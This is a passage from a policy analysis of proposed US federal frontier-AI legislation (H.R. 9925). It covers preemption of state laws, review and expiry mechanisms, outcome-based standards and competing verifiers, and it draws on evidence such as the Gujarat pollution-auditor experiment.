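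Under Trahan's November outline, the federal law would override weaker state rules but let states set stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The law would then cover the one danger that all three companies' frameworks included but the American definitions omitted. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. No bill text had appeared by the end of November. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so any version will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

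A federal floor would let states keep experimenting, but someone would have to decide which state laws are above it. Deadlines for reporting incidents are easy to compare, because 24 hours is stricter than 72. Audits can be harder. Suppose federal law requires a yearly audit that only checks compliance, while a state requires one every two years that also judges whether the safeguards are adequate. A court could reasonably call the state's law stronger because its audit is more demanding, or weaker because its audit is less frequent. Developers would have to follow both laws until the court decided.

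The floor would also let states experiment only with stricter rules. A state could not drop a reporting duty it found useless, or exempt more young companies from it, because either change would offer less protection than federal law. So although this version would do the most to help states learn about safety, they would learn little from it about how to spare new entrants.

Industry responds that one national rule is cheaper to follow. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued in the debate with Fiefia that inconsistent state requirements could burden smaller businesses most. That is plausible for a company subject to several different state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by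 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. This figure is much less persuasive, because it rests on the association's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general. Three nearly identical frontier laws that apply to a handful of companies can account for very little of it.

State experiments with AI rules can fail even without a federal statute to block them. Utah's HB 286, which Fiefia wrote, used the same compute threshold as California and would have added child protection plans for popular chatbots. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

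### Why a scheduled review may change nothing

A duty to review a rule is much weaker than a duty to fix it. California's department can only recommend changes, and the same is true of the reviewer in a rival federal proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn. According to her office's summary, the White House science office would assess the frontier rules every year and make recommendations, while the bill would displace state laws on catastrophic risk. If Congress ignored the recommendations, nobody else could act on them. Outdated numbers can stay in rules for a long time. The $75 million limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley rules stayed the same through more than two decades of inflation.

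The evidence may also be one-sided. Frontier developers write the incident reports and risk summaries, and in a group this small even an anonymous summary may have to be vague to avoid identifying anyone. H.R. 9925 would also let members of the public report incidents, but it would not require the Under Secretary to review those reports, as it would the developers'. A regulator that learns mainly from incumbents may come to see their methods as the natural ones. A company that gave up on building a frontier model because of the rules files no report, so evidence of how the rules hinder entrants is the most likely to be missing. Officials would have to seek it out, for example by asking investors and developers just below the thresholds what had influenced their plans.

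Frequent revision also has a cost, and much of it is fixed. If each yearly update of the federal requirements took $300,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time, it would add 21% to the cost of the light compliance programme estimated earlier, but only 1.5% to that of the heavy one. Incumbents also have staff who can comment on a proposed rule, and perhaps change it, while a smaller firm may learn of the rule only after it is final.

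Still, the amount is small for any firm that would have to pay it. A developer in the bill's large tier has spent at least $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year, so $300,000 is less than 0.1% of its annual spending. Short notice is probably a bigger problem than cost. The bill guarantees 180 days' notice of changes to the thresholds but not of changes to the framework requirements, and ordinary federal procedure usually requires only 30 days. Requiring 180 days for both would help a small compliance team considerably.

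### Expiry dates, outcome standards and competing verifiers

An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to keep a rule. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that under the June draft, the developers' duties and the bar on state laws would both have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. That is fairer than letting the duties lapse while the states remain blocked. But a divided Congress could let a useful law die by doing nothing. Texas has reviewed its state agencies under expiry dates since 1977 and has abolished several dozen, so the method can produce real decisions. However, Texas has a permanent commission that studies each agency first, and Congress has no equivalent for AI.

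Outcome-based standards would set a required result and leave the method to the developer. They should stay useful longer than a list of tests, and they would suit a newcomer with an unusual approach to safety. The usual example of success is the American acid rain programme of 1990, which limited power stations' total sulphur emissions and let each company choose how to comply. Compliance cost less than most forecasters expected. The programme worked because instruments in the chimneys measured the sulphur continuously. Nobody has a comparable way to measure a model's chance of helping to cause a catastrophe, and a year without a disaster is poor evidence that the safeguards work. H.R. 9925's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks is an outcome standard with this problem, and in practice it would depend on the judgement of whoever applied it.

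Under the bill, competing verifiers would make that judgement. Each would propose its own methods and explain how it would keep them up to date, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if technology made its methods obsolete. Of the three remedies, this is the most promising for learning, since several organisations could try different methods at once and regulators could compare their results on the same few companies. But competition could also reward the verifier that scrutinised companies least.

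Good experimental evidence on that risk comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

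H.R. 9925 would ban payment by results for the yearly compliance audits and have the Under Secretary write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, but developers would still choose their own auditors and verifiers. The Gujarat experiment suggests that letting them choose is the main weakness. Congress could have the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on the largest developers. It could also have the Under Secretary order a second verifier to repeat a sample of assessments, which the bill's power to demand extra assessments already makes possible. The gain might be smaller than in Gujarat, because pollution is far easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model. But if two verifiers disagreed about the same model, the regulator would at least have evidence that did not come from the developer.
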